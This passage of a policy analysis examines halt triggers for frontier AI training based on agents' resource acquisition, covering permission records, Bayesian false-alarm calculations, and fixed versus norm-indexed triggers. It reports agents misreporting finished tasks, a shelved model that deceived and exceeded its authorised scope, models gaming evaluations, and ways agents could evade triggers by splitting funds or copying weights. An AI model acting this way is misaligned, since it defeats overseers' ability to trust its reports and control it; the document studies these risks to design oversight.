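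The agents also took surprisingly little initiative. OpenClaw let them schedule tasks and wake themselves, but they rarely did so unless their owners told them to, and they kept asking for detailed instructions. They needed a lot of human help even to set up their email accounts. One agent lost access to its own mail when it reset its email account to protect a secret. A researcher who was not its owner had persuaded it to protect the secret and had approved the reset twice.

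This evidence is ten months old, and newer agents work alone for much longer. It does show that agents' level of access can differ greatly from their level of initiative, so a survey of permissions would not predict how actively agents use them. The agents' own accounts could not provide that information reliably either, because in several cases they reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

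### A sample norm record

A norm record is a dated list of what agents commonly have permission to do. Each row covers one class of deployment and one permission, because a row that said only "AI agents have system access" would group read-only access to a calendar with use of an administrator's password. The date should be when the permission applied or when someone measured it, not when a report came out.

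The sample below uses public data available on 5 December 2026. "Filled" means a source gives the information directly, "Proxy" means the figure measures something related, and "Empty" means none of the sources described above provides a usable figure. The permission, date and source cells are all filled.

| Class of deployment | Permission | Share of agents holding it | Typical limit | Date | Source |
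|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, command-line users | Run some shell commands without asking | Filled: 49.5% of active users | Filled: 5% of users allow every command, and 43% have rules nearly as broad | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, interactive sessions | Skip permission prompts from the start | Proxy: 25% of sessions | Empty | Mid-2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans | Act after an automated check | Empty: it is the default, but the share who keep it is missing | Filled: if it cannot make progress, manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session | 14 August 2026 | Anthropic |
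| Dots | Work in the apps a user connects | Empty | Empty: each user decides what a dot may do alone | 29 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Dots in the United States | Buy things through ChatGPT Wallet | Empty | Proxy: the user approves each purchase, but typical amounts are missing | 2 December 2026 | Keverenge |
| OpenClaw on a personal computer | Reach all local files, credentials and services | Empty | Proxy: the default settings restrict some tools and commands | February 2026 | Shapira and colleagues |
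| Public MCP servers | Make payments | Proxy: 8% of servers | Empty | February 2026 | Stein |
| Customers' agents built on Claude | Take irreversible actions | Proxy: 0.8% of tool calls | Empty | Early 2026 | Anthropic |

Only one of the eight cells for the share of agents is properly filled, and it covers a single coding product. Programmers adopted agents early and can usually test or undo what the agents do, so their habits are a poor guide to what people allow in banking or medicine. The cell also counts users instead of agents, which is a reasonable substitute only if each user's rules apply to all the agents they run.

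The share of users who skip the prompts can be very different from the share of sessions in which they are skipped. Suppose ten people each run 50 sessions a month and always skip the prompts, while ninety people each run one session and never do. Only 10% of users skip the prompts, but they do so in 85% of all sessions. An inspector who encounters an agent at random is more likely to see a heavy user's session, so the share of sessions is the better comparison for that inspector. To learn how many people are willing to grant the permission, the inspector would need the share of users. The record should state which share it gives.

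It should also state how large each class is. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and spring 2026, so a permission could reach far more projects even if the percentage of agents holding it stayed the same. For self-hosted agents, even the total is unclear. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, but registrations don't show what an agent can access or whether the same owner registered many others.

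The companies that run these products could fill many of the empty cells from their own logs, though who should keep the record is a separate question. For each permission, they could report how many agents held it on a given day, how many used it, and the median and 90th-percentile limits. The median would show the typical limit, and the 90th percentile would show how high a limit must be to rank in the top tenth.

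The largest gap in the record is spending. The payment protocols have fields for an exact budget, but the record does not contain a typical budget for any class of agent. An agreement could easily set a trigger today at "ten times the usual spending limit for a purchasing agent", but an outside inspector could not apply it without a figure for the usual limit.

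## Calculating how much evidence an acquisition still carries

Even a complete norm record shows only how many ordinary agents have a permission. To judge how strongly an acquisition indicates danger, an inspector also needs to know how often dangerous agents make it and how rare those agents are. An acquisition becomes weaker evidence if ordinary agents start making it too. It also becomes weaker evidence if dangerous agents can make it without exceeding their permission, which a drafter who has fixed the first problem may overlook.

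### Base rates and likelihood ratios

The base rate is the share of agents that are dangerous, meaning that they seek power seriously enough to justify a halt. If 10 agents in 10,000 are dangerous, the base rate is 0.1%. The odds that an agent is dangerous, before considering what it has done, are then 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a sign appears in dangerous agents than in ordinary ones. A sign with a ratio of 1 is equally common in both and proves nothing. Bayes' rule combines the two numbers:

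odds after seeing the sign = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

Lie detectors show how much the base rate matters. The National Research Council, in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), considered a test with a likelihood ratio of a little over 4. If investigators give it to criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to a little over 4 to 1, so 81% of the people who fail are lying. If an agency gives the same test to all its employees, and 1 in 1,000 is a serious security risk, only 0.4% of those who fail are lying. The Council found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per true one far more than the test's accuracy or threshold does.

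Accuracy figures for agent monitors can mislead for the same reason. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 97% to 99% of the runs a monitor flagged as failed had in fact failed, but so had 87% of all runs in the test. By Bayes' rule, a flag was only about 5 to 14 times as likely on a failed run as on a successful one (the likelihood ratio). With that ratio, if one run in 1,000 failed, about 99% of the flags would be wrong.

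### One population, four cases

This example uses invented numbers. An inspectorate monitors 10,000 agents for a month, and 10 of them are dangerous. In cases (a) and (b), an alarm goes off when an agent opens a new funded account. In cases (c) and (d), it goes off when an agent acquires something beyond its recorded permission.

| Case | Dangerous agents that set off the alarm | Ordinary agents that set it off | Likelihood ratio | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
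|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Few ordinary agents open accounts | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 8 | About 10 | 44% |
| (b) Many ordinary agents open accounts | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 8 | About 3,000 | 0.3% |
| (c) Only acquisitions beyond permission count | 50% | 0.2% | 250 | 5 | About 20 | 20% |
| (d) The same alarm after permissions widen | 10% | 0.2% | 50 | 1 | About 20 | 5% |

Case (a) resembles the years when agents held almost nothing. Eight of the ten dangerous agents open an account, and so do about ten of the 9,990 ordinary ones. The odds after an alarm are 1/999 × 800, or about 0.8 to 1, so 44% of alarms come from dangerous agents. The alarm is strong evidence, because an agent that sets it off is over 400 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random.

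In case (b), companies now routinely let their agents open accounts. The dangerous agents behave as before, so the alarm still catches eight of them. But it also goes off for about 3,000 ordinary agents, roughly 375 for every dangerous one it catches.

A trigger could lose most of its value early, before many people would call it normal for agents to open accounts. If just 1% of ordinary agents opened them, there would be about 100 false alarms, and only 7% of alarms would be right.

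In case (c), the drafter responds by counting only acquisitions that exceed an agent's recorded permissions. Approved accounts no longer set off the alarm, which leaves about 20 false alarms from causes such as expired mandates. The alarm catches three fewer dangerous agents, because some can get what they need within their permissions, but one alarm in five now identifies a dangerous agent.

Principals who used to allow $60 then raise the limit to $1,000. In case (d), only one of the ten dangerous agents still needs to exceed its limit, so the other nine go undetected. The number of false alarms stays at 20, so an inspector who tracked only false alarms would see no change.

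### When the dangerous act is permitted

From (a) to (b), the trigger produces more false alarms but still catches the same dangerous agents. An inspectorate with enough staff could check all 3,000 alarms and find the eight dangerous agents. From (c) to (d), the true alarms disappear, so extra staff would have nothing to investigate. Redefining the event as an acquisition beyond permission therefore removes the added false alarms but does not restore the missing true ones.

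The second loss also makes the absence of an alarm less reassuring. In case (a), 2 of the 9,982 agents that set off no alarm are dangerous, so such an agent is about one-fifth as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. In case (d), 9 of the 9,979 agents that set off no alarm are dangerous, which is almost the same as the initial rate of 10 in 10,000. A month with few alarms would then be almost no evidence of safety, even though it would look like success. The National Research Council warned that too much faith in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other security measures, and a trigger that rarely fires could have the same effect.

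The polygraph report gives its own example of 10 spies among 10,000 employees. A sensitive setting catches 8 of the spies but wrongly implicates 1,598 loyal employees, while a less sensitive one catches only 2 spies and wrongly implicates 39 loyal employees. Somebody chooses the setting in that example, but in case (d) the trigger becomes less sensitive without anyone deciding that it should, because thousands of principals raise their agents' limits for their own reasons.

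Vague permissions can cause misses too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* tested the product's automated check on 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised, and the check let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one example, the user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the check treated this as consent to overwrite the change's history. A permission-based trigger could make the same mistake whenever the recorded permission was loosely worded.

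### Why a halt needs a confirming step

Even in case (a), which has the most reliable alarm of the four, a rule that stopped training at the first alarm would be unworkable. If agents act independently, the chance that none of the 9,990 ordinary ones sets off a false alarm in a month is 0.999^9,990, or about 1 in 22,000. Real agents are not independent, since one software update could lead thousands of them to open accounts in the same week. The resulting cluster of false alarms could look like a coordinated attempt to gain resources.

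Growth in the number of agents can cancel out the benefit of a lower false alarm rate. Axelsson (1999) argued that systems for detecting computer break-ins need a false alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000 for a substantial share of their alarms to be real. At that rate, 9,990 ordinary agents would have about a 10% chance of producing a false alarm in a month, while a million ordinary agents would produce about ten false alarms a month.

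Halting once can be worthwhile even if the alarm is probably false. If missing a dangerous agent is 100 times as bad as halting for nothing, a single halt makes sense whenever the odds of danger are better than 1 to 100, which they are even in case (d). But all four cases produce false alarms in practically every month, so if the parties halted each time, training would hardly ever restart, and they would have something close to a permanent ban without having agreed to one.

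A confirming step is a second check, made before any halt, that uses evidence the alarm did not use. Suppose investigators question the principal and read the agent's logs, confirming 90% of true alarms and 1% of false ones (these numbers are also invented). This check has a likelihood ratio of 90. In case (a), a confirmation raises the odds that the agent is dangerous from 0.8:1 to about 72:1, and the chance of confirming any false alarm in a month falls to about 10%. In case (b), the investigators would have to examine 3,000 agents and would still confirm about 30 ordinary ones along with seven dangerous ones. In case (d), they would probably confirm the one true alarm but would never examine the other nine dangerous agents.

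Doctors can use imperfect screening tests because they can often follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The polygraph has no such follow-up, so the National Research Council advised agencies that use it to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for acting against an employee. An alarm about an agent should also be only a reason to investigate, although investigators would at least have permission records and logs to check.

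Rechecking the same evidence more carefully can also help, but it can miss more excessive actions. On its own, the first stage of Claude Code's check wrongly blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of those that go too far. A second, slower stage reviews whatever the first one flagged. Together they wrongly block only 0.4% of ordinary actions but miss 17% of excessive ones. This raises the likelihood ratio of a block from about 11 to about 200.

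These rates apply to single actions, and an agent takes many. If 200 of its ordinary actions went through the check, the chance of at least one wrongful block would be about 55%. That rate is tolerable in Claude Code, where a wrongful block usually means one retry. A wrongful halt to frontier training would be far more disruptive, so a halt needs stronger confirmation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain of checks for the company's internal agents, with probes of the model's internal activity, an AI reviewer and two further layers of investigation before people respond.

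How investigators receive cases may affect how carefully they review them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Some of those users may have preferred a different plan, so more careful review doesn't explain the whole gap. The gap is still a reason to give investigators a few complete cases instead of a stream of single purchases.

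Inspectors could also wait to see whether more alarms follow. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring signals, which makes the system useless. The number of alarms can itself be evidence. In case (a), ordinary agents alone would produce 18 or more alarms in only about 1.4% of months, so 18 alarms would suggest that something was wrong before anyone knew which agents were responsible. In case (b), ordinary alarms typically vary by about 46 from month to month, so eight extra ones would not stand out. The method works only if inspectors know the current ordinary rate. If that rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the ten extra false alarms would look like an increase in dangerous agents.

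### Signs that experts trust

An inspector could also use signs other than acquisitions. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, mainly from public information. Working through the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, they interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI security and open-source investigation, and listed 12 observable traces.

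The three experts who assessed behavioural signs all put most trust in what an agent produces. They pointed to work that goes far beyond what the task requires and to work that is very sophisticated for a trivial goal. They trusted timing least, because an agent can time its activity to match office hours. In a separate interview, a cybersecurity director recommended monitoring traffic to the companies that run frontier models, since an agent that relies on such a model must contact it to reason.

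These opinions do not translate directly into likelihood ratios for a halt trigger, because the three experts were comparing autonomous AI with human attackers who use AI. An inspector has to tell dangerous agents from ordinary ones. Over-thoroughness may distinguish an agent from a human attacker well, but ordinary agents overdo things too, as Anthropic's 52 cases show. Ordinary agents also contact model providers all day, so only unusual traffic would count as evidence. Bollinger and colleagues report that a rogue agent's use of computing power is hard to distinguish from legitimate automated traffic, and that most of the relevant records are private. One security engineer told them that years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically had "never really succeeded", and that lists of known threat patterns had worked better.

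The experts also warned about commercial noise, meaning dramatic accounts of AI behaviour that may serve a company's interests. One practitioner's example was Moltbook, the social network for agents, where people seem to have run or directed many of the supposedly autonomous accounts. Commercial noise could distort the calculation in either direction. A staged story about a rogue agent adds a false alarm, while a company that exaggerates how freely its customers use agents makes the ordinary rate look too high. Bollinger and colleagues recommend checking such accounts, as well as safety disclosures, against technical evidence that doesn't come from the company.

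Oversight may weaken because agents are useful. According to the interviews, people review a helpful agent's work less critically, lose track of what it has done and gradually give it authority they never meant to hand over. One software engineer expected cases in which "humans allowed them to do that because they got lazy". *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes a similar finding from older research on automation, that operators check a system less as it fails less often.

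Case (c) can become case (d) when, after a few hundred uneventful purchases, a manager raises the agent's limit to save time without thinking about what a dangerous agent could do with it. The confirming step could weaken too, since an investigator who has cleared 20 false alarms may expect the next alarm to be false.

Bollinger and colleagues describe one scenario in which an agent escapes its developer and gathers resources, and another in which an institution gives an agent broad access and the agent drifts away from what the institution wanted. They consider the second the nearer danger. Current systems already have the abilities it requires, and it leaves fewer traces because the agent already has what it needs. If they are right, the nine missed agents in case (d) are a more urgent problem than the 3,000 false alarms in case (b).

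### Replacing the invented numbers

The ordinary rate would be the easiest number to measure, because companies should be able to tell from their logs what share of their agents opened a funded account in a month, and what share did so without a recorded permission. They would have to count agents, since Schwab's login figures and the growth in payment servers are not counts of agents.

The permission records would also have to be almost complete. If missing records made another 1% of ordinary agents look unauthorised, case (c) would have about 120 false alarms instead of 20, and only 4% of its alarms would be right.

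An average false-alarm rate across all ordinary agents could hide large differences between them. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of agents that attackers had taken over. One detector, set to catch 80% of attacks, flagged 12% of plainly harmless runs but 39% of harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks. With attacks in 2% of runs, it produced about 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, the base rate in the worked example, only 0.4% of its alerts would be right. Another detector in the comparison was right more than half the time at 2%, so accuracy also depends on the method. To a halt trigger, a purchasing agent probably looks more like a power-seeking agent than a calendar assistant does, so the false-alarm rate needs to be estimated separately for each class of agent.

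The rate among dangerous agents would have to come mainly from experiments, because nobody has a large sample of known dangerous agents in ordinary use. Researchers could give test agents a hidden goal and count how many acquired resources, then repeat the test with wider permissions to see how many still needed to exceed them. Without the second test, they could not tell case (c) from case (d). Small tests would leave a lot of doubt, since if eight of ten agents opened an account, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Agents deliberately given a bad goal may also behave differently from agents that acquired one by accident in training.

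The base rate is the hardest number to establish. The National Research Council concluded that nobody ever knows the true base rate in a screening programme, though rough bounds are possible. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest level of severity. This suggests that the behaviour the monitor could detect was very rare, at least among those agents at that time. But the figures date from March 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

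The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank whose work Bollinger and colleagues describe, found 698 credible incidents related to scheming in more than 183,000 transcripts that users had shared publicly. That is about 0.4%, or four times the base rate in the worked example. People are more likely to share strange conversations than dull ones, and many of the incidents would not come close to justifying a halt, so this figure is not an estimate of how many agents are dangerous.

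Waiting for rare failures to occur in tests is slow. 3,000 runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 1,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) proposes altering a model so that the failure happens more often, then correcting the estimate for the alteration. This might show how often a model does a specified harmful thing, but it wouldn't help with a failure nobody had thought to specify.

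The parties to an agreement may therefore never settle on a base rate. With the other numbers in case (a) unchanged, 7% of alarms would be right if one agent in 10,000 were dangerous, and 89% if 100 in 10,000 were. The likelihood ratio would be 800 either way. A drafter could publish a dated likelihood ratio for each trigger, along with the share of dangerous agents it misses, and let each party apply its own estimate of how common dangerous agents are.

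## Choosing between fixed, permission-based and norm-indexed triggers

A likelihood ratio measures how strong an alarm is as evidence today, but the parties also have to decide what to do with the trigger as that ratio falls. They could keep the trigger fixed, tie it to what each principal has permitted, or let it move with the deployment norm. AI companies already face a similar choice when they assess marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to some baseline.

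### Why a trigger might follow practice

If a treaty signed in 2024 had required a halt whenever an agent gained the use of a payment card, a ChatGPT subscriber could have met that condition by December 2026 by ordering toner. No government would stop frontier training for that, so the parties would either repeal the clause or ignore it. Ignoring it would be worse, because they would learn that they could ignore the treaty's other clauses too. Three developers dropped or downgraded their replication thresholds, which suggests that triggers people consider outdated don't last, although a company can change its own policy more easily than states can amend a treaty.

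False halts are also disruptive, mostly because of the work needed to restart. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞. But after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had to review each research workload separately before letting it resume, and some needed further changes. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company had not said when its largest reinforcement learning run would restart. A treaty halt could impose similar work on every developer at once.

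The companies' case for assessing marginal risk also applies to halt triggers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says safety frameworks are especially valuable when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds little risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get. By the same logic, halting training because one more agent has a $500 budget would achieve little if a million agents already have one.

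This reasoning suits misuse better than a resource trigger. If one model refuses to help an attacker, another may agree, so the refusal does less good when alternatives are available. A resource trigger is meant to provide evidence of what an agent is trying to do. Common practice is relevant because it shows how often harmless agents acquire the same resources, and indexing the trigger to it is a sensible way to limit false alarms. But the fact that a practice is common does not show that it is safe.

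### How products could raise the level

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., October 2025) found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The clause drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). Even with those conditions, the least careful developer could set a low standard that the others only had to beat slightly.

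Under a norm-indexed trigger, a developer could raise the trigger level by selling a product, without weakening a safeguard. Suppose every purchasing agent has a $500 limit and the trigger is ten times the median. If a company that runs 60% of these agents raises its default limit to $2,000, the trigger rises from $5,000 to $20,000 for everyone's agents. The company might not even be thinking about the trigger. OpenAI, for example, had obvious commercial reasons to turn dots on by default for large organisations.

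Slow growth is harder to notice. If the usual limit rises by 10% a quarter, it will be almost seven times as high after five years. At each review, the parties would see only a 10% rise, and the average agent would never come close to ten times the current norm. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, warn that each new model can look safe beside existing ones while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls repeated comparison with earlier open-weight releases "a slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), citing Alaga and Chen, adds that the overall danger could grow undetected. These warnings rest on argument rather than measured effects of a moving baseline, and norms can also tighten, as the banks' restrictions in October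 showed.

Williams and colleagues explain why comparing a model with its rivals works especially badly for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, adding a second such model nearly doubles the total risk. With ten independent models, the chance that at least one escapes is about 9.6%, yet an inspector who compared the tenth with the other nine would find nothing unusual. They add that a regulator would be unlikely to let an airline lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

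Their brief also mentions a kind of indexing that doesn't loosen. Under GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the standard rises as systems become safer. A resource trigger could work the same way, with a level that falls automatically when practice tightens but rises only if the parties agree. But a lower level would cause more false alarms, as with the agent that checked its user's bank balance every morning.

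A drafter who indexes a trigger to a norm should also cap it in dollars. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a trigger set at ten times the usual limit lets an agent hold $4,500 more than usual when the norm is $500, but $45,000 more when the norm is $5,000.

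The index could follow human capabilities and confidence in safety instead of products. OpenAI has proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The limits would move as confidence in safety improved and human capabilities grew, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further. Selling more agents would not directly raise such a limit. But the parties would have to agree on how to measure confidence, and the proposal does not settle what the first threshold is or how developers would pass it.

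### What a fixed trigger gains and loses

Someone in 2031 could apply a fixed $1,000 trigger without surveying agents or arguing about what counts as normal. Outsiders can't easily check many AI companies' current standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it assessed a score below 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms that others could verify. A developer also can't raise a fixed trigger by selling more products.

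But a fixed trigger can become outdated, either because it starts to catch ordinary behaviour, as the payment card clause would have done, or because it misses dangers its drafters did not foresee. eWeek reports that OpenAI considered its first framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that could hack autonomously. A list of dangerous acquisitions from the same period might include bank accounts and rented servers but leave out saved logins. Inspectors would soon notice a trigger that caught too much, because the alarms would pile up, but they might not notice one that missed a new danger until after an incident.

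People and agents who know a limit can also stay just below it. A company could give each agent $999, and an agent that wanted $2,500 could spread it across three wallets, much as people split deposits to avoid cash-reporting thresholds. To catch this, inspectors would have to link the wallets, as they would with separate mandates. Capability thresholds have a related weakness. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model might therefore score below a threshold that it would cross in practice, even if its developer is honest.

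### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

A permission-based trigger can adjust to an agent's growing powers without being amended. When an office manager gives the agent $2,000 for printers, the trigger changes to allow that spending, and inspectors only have to check whether the agent exceeded its permissions.

OpenAI used a similar test in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it kept to its authorised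 scope and whether it reported what it had done.

Neither evaluation required OpenAI to decide how much access was too much. The reporting result also matters to anyone who relies on permission records, because inspectors may have only the agent's account of some actions. If the agent misreports them, a breach can look like authorised work.

The decision shows that a developer will sometimes act on this kind of evidence to its own disadvantage. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. But the decision is a poor precedent for a halt. Davis (2026), summarizing the Wall Street Journal's report, notes that OpenAI withheld a product and kept the same base model for further research. OpenAI also had an advantage that inspectors would usually lack, because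 a company that designs a test can specify exactly what the model may do, while everyday instructions, such as an office manager's, are seldom so precise.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor also reintroduces a moving baseline. If each model only had to match the last one, a series of small declines could pass if each fell within the margin of error. OpenAI spoke of a "bar", which suggests a standard beyond the previous model's score. A treaty that borrowed these evaluations would have to state that standard as a number.

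### When people approve every step

A permission-based trigger can have nothing to detect when permissions are broad, as with the open wallet and, in the worked example, the nine dangerous agents that no longer had to exceed their limits. Those agents were seeking power, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society even if no AI system tried to take it.

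The argument begins with the idea that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of this work, institutions will have less reason to look after people. Competition will also push them to delegate more to AI, since a company that insists on human review may lose business to one that doesn't. Changes in one area can then weaken protections in another, for example when companies use their profits to lobby against regulation. Eventually people might be unable to command resources or influence important decisions, even though every AI system had done what its operators asked.

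A manager might first raise the agent's spending limit, then let it choose suppliers, and later let it set the budget. Each decision might save money, and the records would show that every change was authorized. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the whole economy, including how much AI systems spend without supervision and what fraction of major corporate decisions they mostly make. They would also consider restricting AI ownership of assets, but expect limits on AI influence to be mainly stopgaps because companies would have strong incentives to get around them.

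Tom Davidson disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He thinks the most convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people, not with everyone losing it. People would still own capital, and aligned AI could invest it for them. He guesses that total disempowerment despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also expects people to have time to understand and respond to a gradual problem.

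In a comment titled *Also very rough response*, Kulveit replies that an institution's AI systems will serve the institution, not necessarily the people nominally in charge of it. His example is Britain's tax authority, which collects revenue in the King's name although the King has little say in how the government uses it. Another commenter objects that British kings lost their power through rebellion and the threat of bloodshed, not through quiet drift.

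In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the broader objection that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but none that restrains it, so society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Banks showed such opposition on a small scale in October 2026 when they blocked their customers' agents, even if they were partly protecting their own business.

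Davidson hopes people would respond in time, but that depends on someone measuring the change, which a permission-based trigger would not do. Figures on unsupervised AI spending would be useful whether he or Kulveit is right. A halt to training is less clearly useful, because it would not take authority back from agents already at work. Limits on what people may delegate would address this danger more directly.

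### An inquiry before a halt

The parties could adopt a two-stage design in which a norm-indexed alert starts an inquiry and only a short list of fixed conditions leads to a halt. The list would contain acts that no ordinary product permits, such as an agent copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or disabling the systems that monitor it.

If the alert level drifts upwards, inspectors will fail to open some inquiries that they should, but the conditions for a halt will stay the same. As long as harmless agents almost never copy their weights, doing so remains strong evidence that an agent is harmful, however large agents' budgets become.

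Suppose the usual limit is $500, the alert level is $5,000, and the office agent turns out to control $7,000. Inspectors question the manager and read the logs. If they find that the company approved the money for new computers, they close the inquiry. If they find that the agent used the money to rent a server and copied its weights there, the parties halt training. But they may find that the agent lied about where the money came from, without finding that it copied anything or disabled any monitoring. That would be alarming, but the treaty would not provide for a halt.

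A two-stage design could respond too late, because an agent that has copied itself to another company's server may keep running after its developer stops training. The treaty could allow inspectors to respond to earlier signs by suspending the agent's credentials or pausing the research workload that produced it. OpenAI's workload-by-workload review in August shows that a developer can restart some work while holding back the rest.

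The treaty also has to say what happens if an inquiry is inconclusive, perhaps because logs are missing. If training continues by default, a developer with something to hide can benefit from delay. Stopping training after 30 days would give the developer a reason to cooperate, but an unfounded alert could then do a lot of damage. OpenAI wants developers to produce safety documentation before continuing frontier training, which would put the burden of proof on them. Its initial guidelines include investigations of misalignment incidents, so companies may eventually have records that treaty inspectors could use.

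Inquiries require continuous monitoring, which is expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. Inspectors would also need enough staff to follow up alerts.

Fixed halt conditions could differ by stage of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model in a sealed research environment should not need to open an account, so opening one could be a condition for a halt, though it might be routine for an office purchasing agent. Changes in commercial practice would then have little effect on the condition for research models.

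### Whether forbidden acts will stay forbidden

Some agents could already copy their own weights for harmless reasons. A company that runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, might ask its agent to move the whole system to a larger server, and the agent would have to copy the model it runs on. Researchers who test self-replication also ask models to copy themselves. A drafter could exclude these cases by limiting the trigger to unpublished weights that an agent copies outside its developer's control. That wording should still work if AI companies begin to let agents manage their data centres, where moving weights between machines would be ordinary maintenance.

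"Disabling oversight" is a more difficult trigger because people do it themselves. Claude Code users, for example, often choose to skip permission prompts. An agent asked to repair a slow computer might restart the computer's monitoring software and so interrupt oversight for a few seconds. A more precise condition would cover an agent that stops, alters or falsifies the records that inspectors rely on.

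Adding "without approval" would exclude most harmless cases, but it would turn the fixed condition into a permission-based one, and the developer could grant the approval. The parties could instead list exemptions by name, such as moving a published model to a new server, and require a joint decision to add another. The list might still grow over the years, but everyone could see by how much.

These acts will probably stay unusual for longer than payments did. Customers wanted agents that could pay because it saved them time, but few want one that falsifies its records. Pressure to allow such acts is more likely to come from AI companies, which could save money by letting agents run more of their research and infrastructure. Drafters should therefore watch what developers allow internally as well as what they sell.

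### Putting a date on the baseline

A dated baseline is a deployment norm that the parties measure on a set date and change only by an explicit joint decision. Williams and colleagues list an earlier state of the world, such as the models available in 2023, as one possible baseline for marginal risk. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state whether their baseline includes modern AI systems.

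For resource acquisition, 2023 would be too early a baseline, because agents then had so little that almost any purchasing agent today would exceed the norm. Suppose the parties measure a usual limit of $500 in December 2026 and set an alert at ten times that amount. If the usual limit then grows by 10% a quarter, it will pass $5,000 after a little over six years. By then, a norm-indexed alert would have risen to more than $50,000. The dated alert would still be at $5,000, and as the number of alerts grew, the parties would have to decide whether agents should have that much money.

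Until the parties make that decision, a dated baseline works exactly like a fixed trigger, so it can become outdated. One party might block an update that all the others consider necessary. The advantage of a dated baseline is its record of where the number came from, which lets a reviewer in 2032 see a cumulative tenfold increase as well as the latest 10% increase.

Choosing the date is also political, because a developer with unusually permissive products would want the parties to measure the norm after those products had spread. Pauly admitted that 1950 was an arbitrary starting point for his fisheries data, but no fishing company's future depended on his choice. The parties would also need spending data, which the sample norm record lacks.

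### What each option detects, misses and costs

The entries in the table are predictions that follow from the arguments for and against each option, not test results.

| Option | What it detects | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
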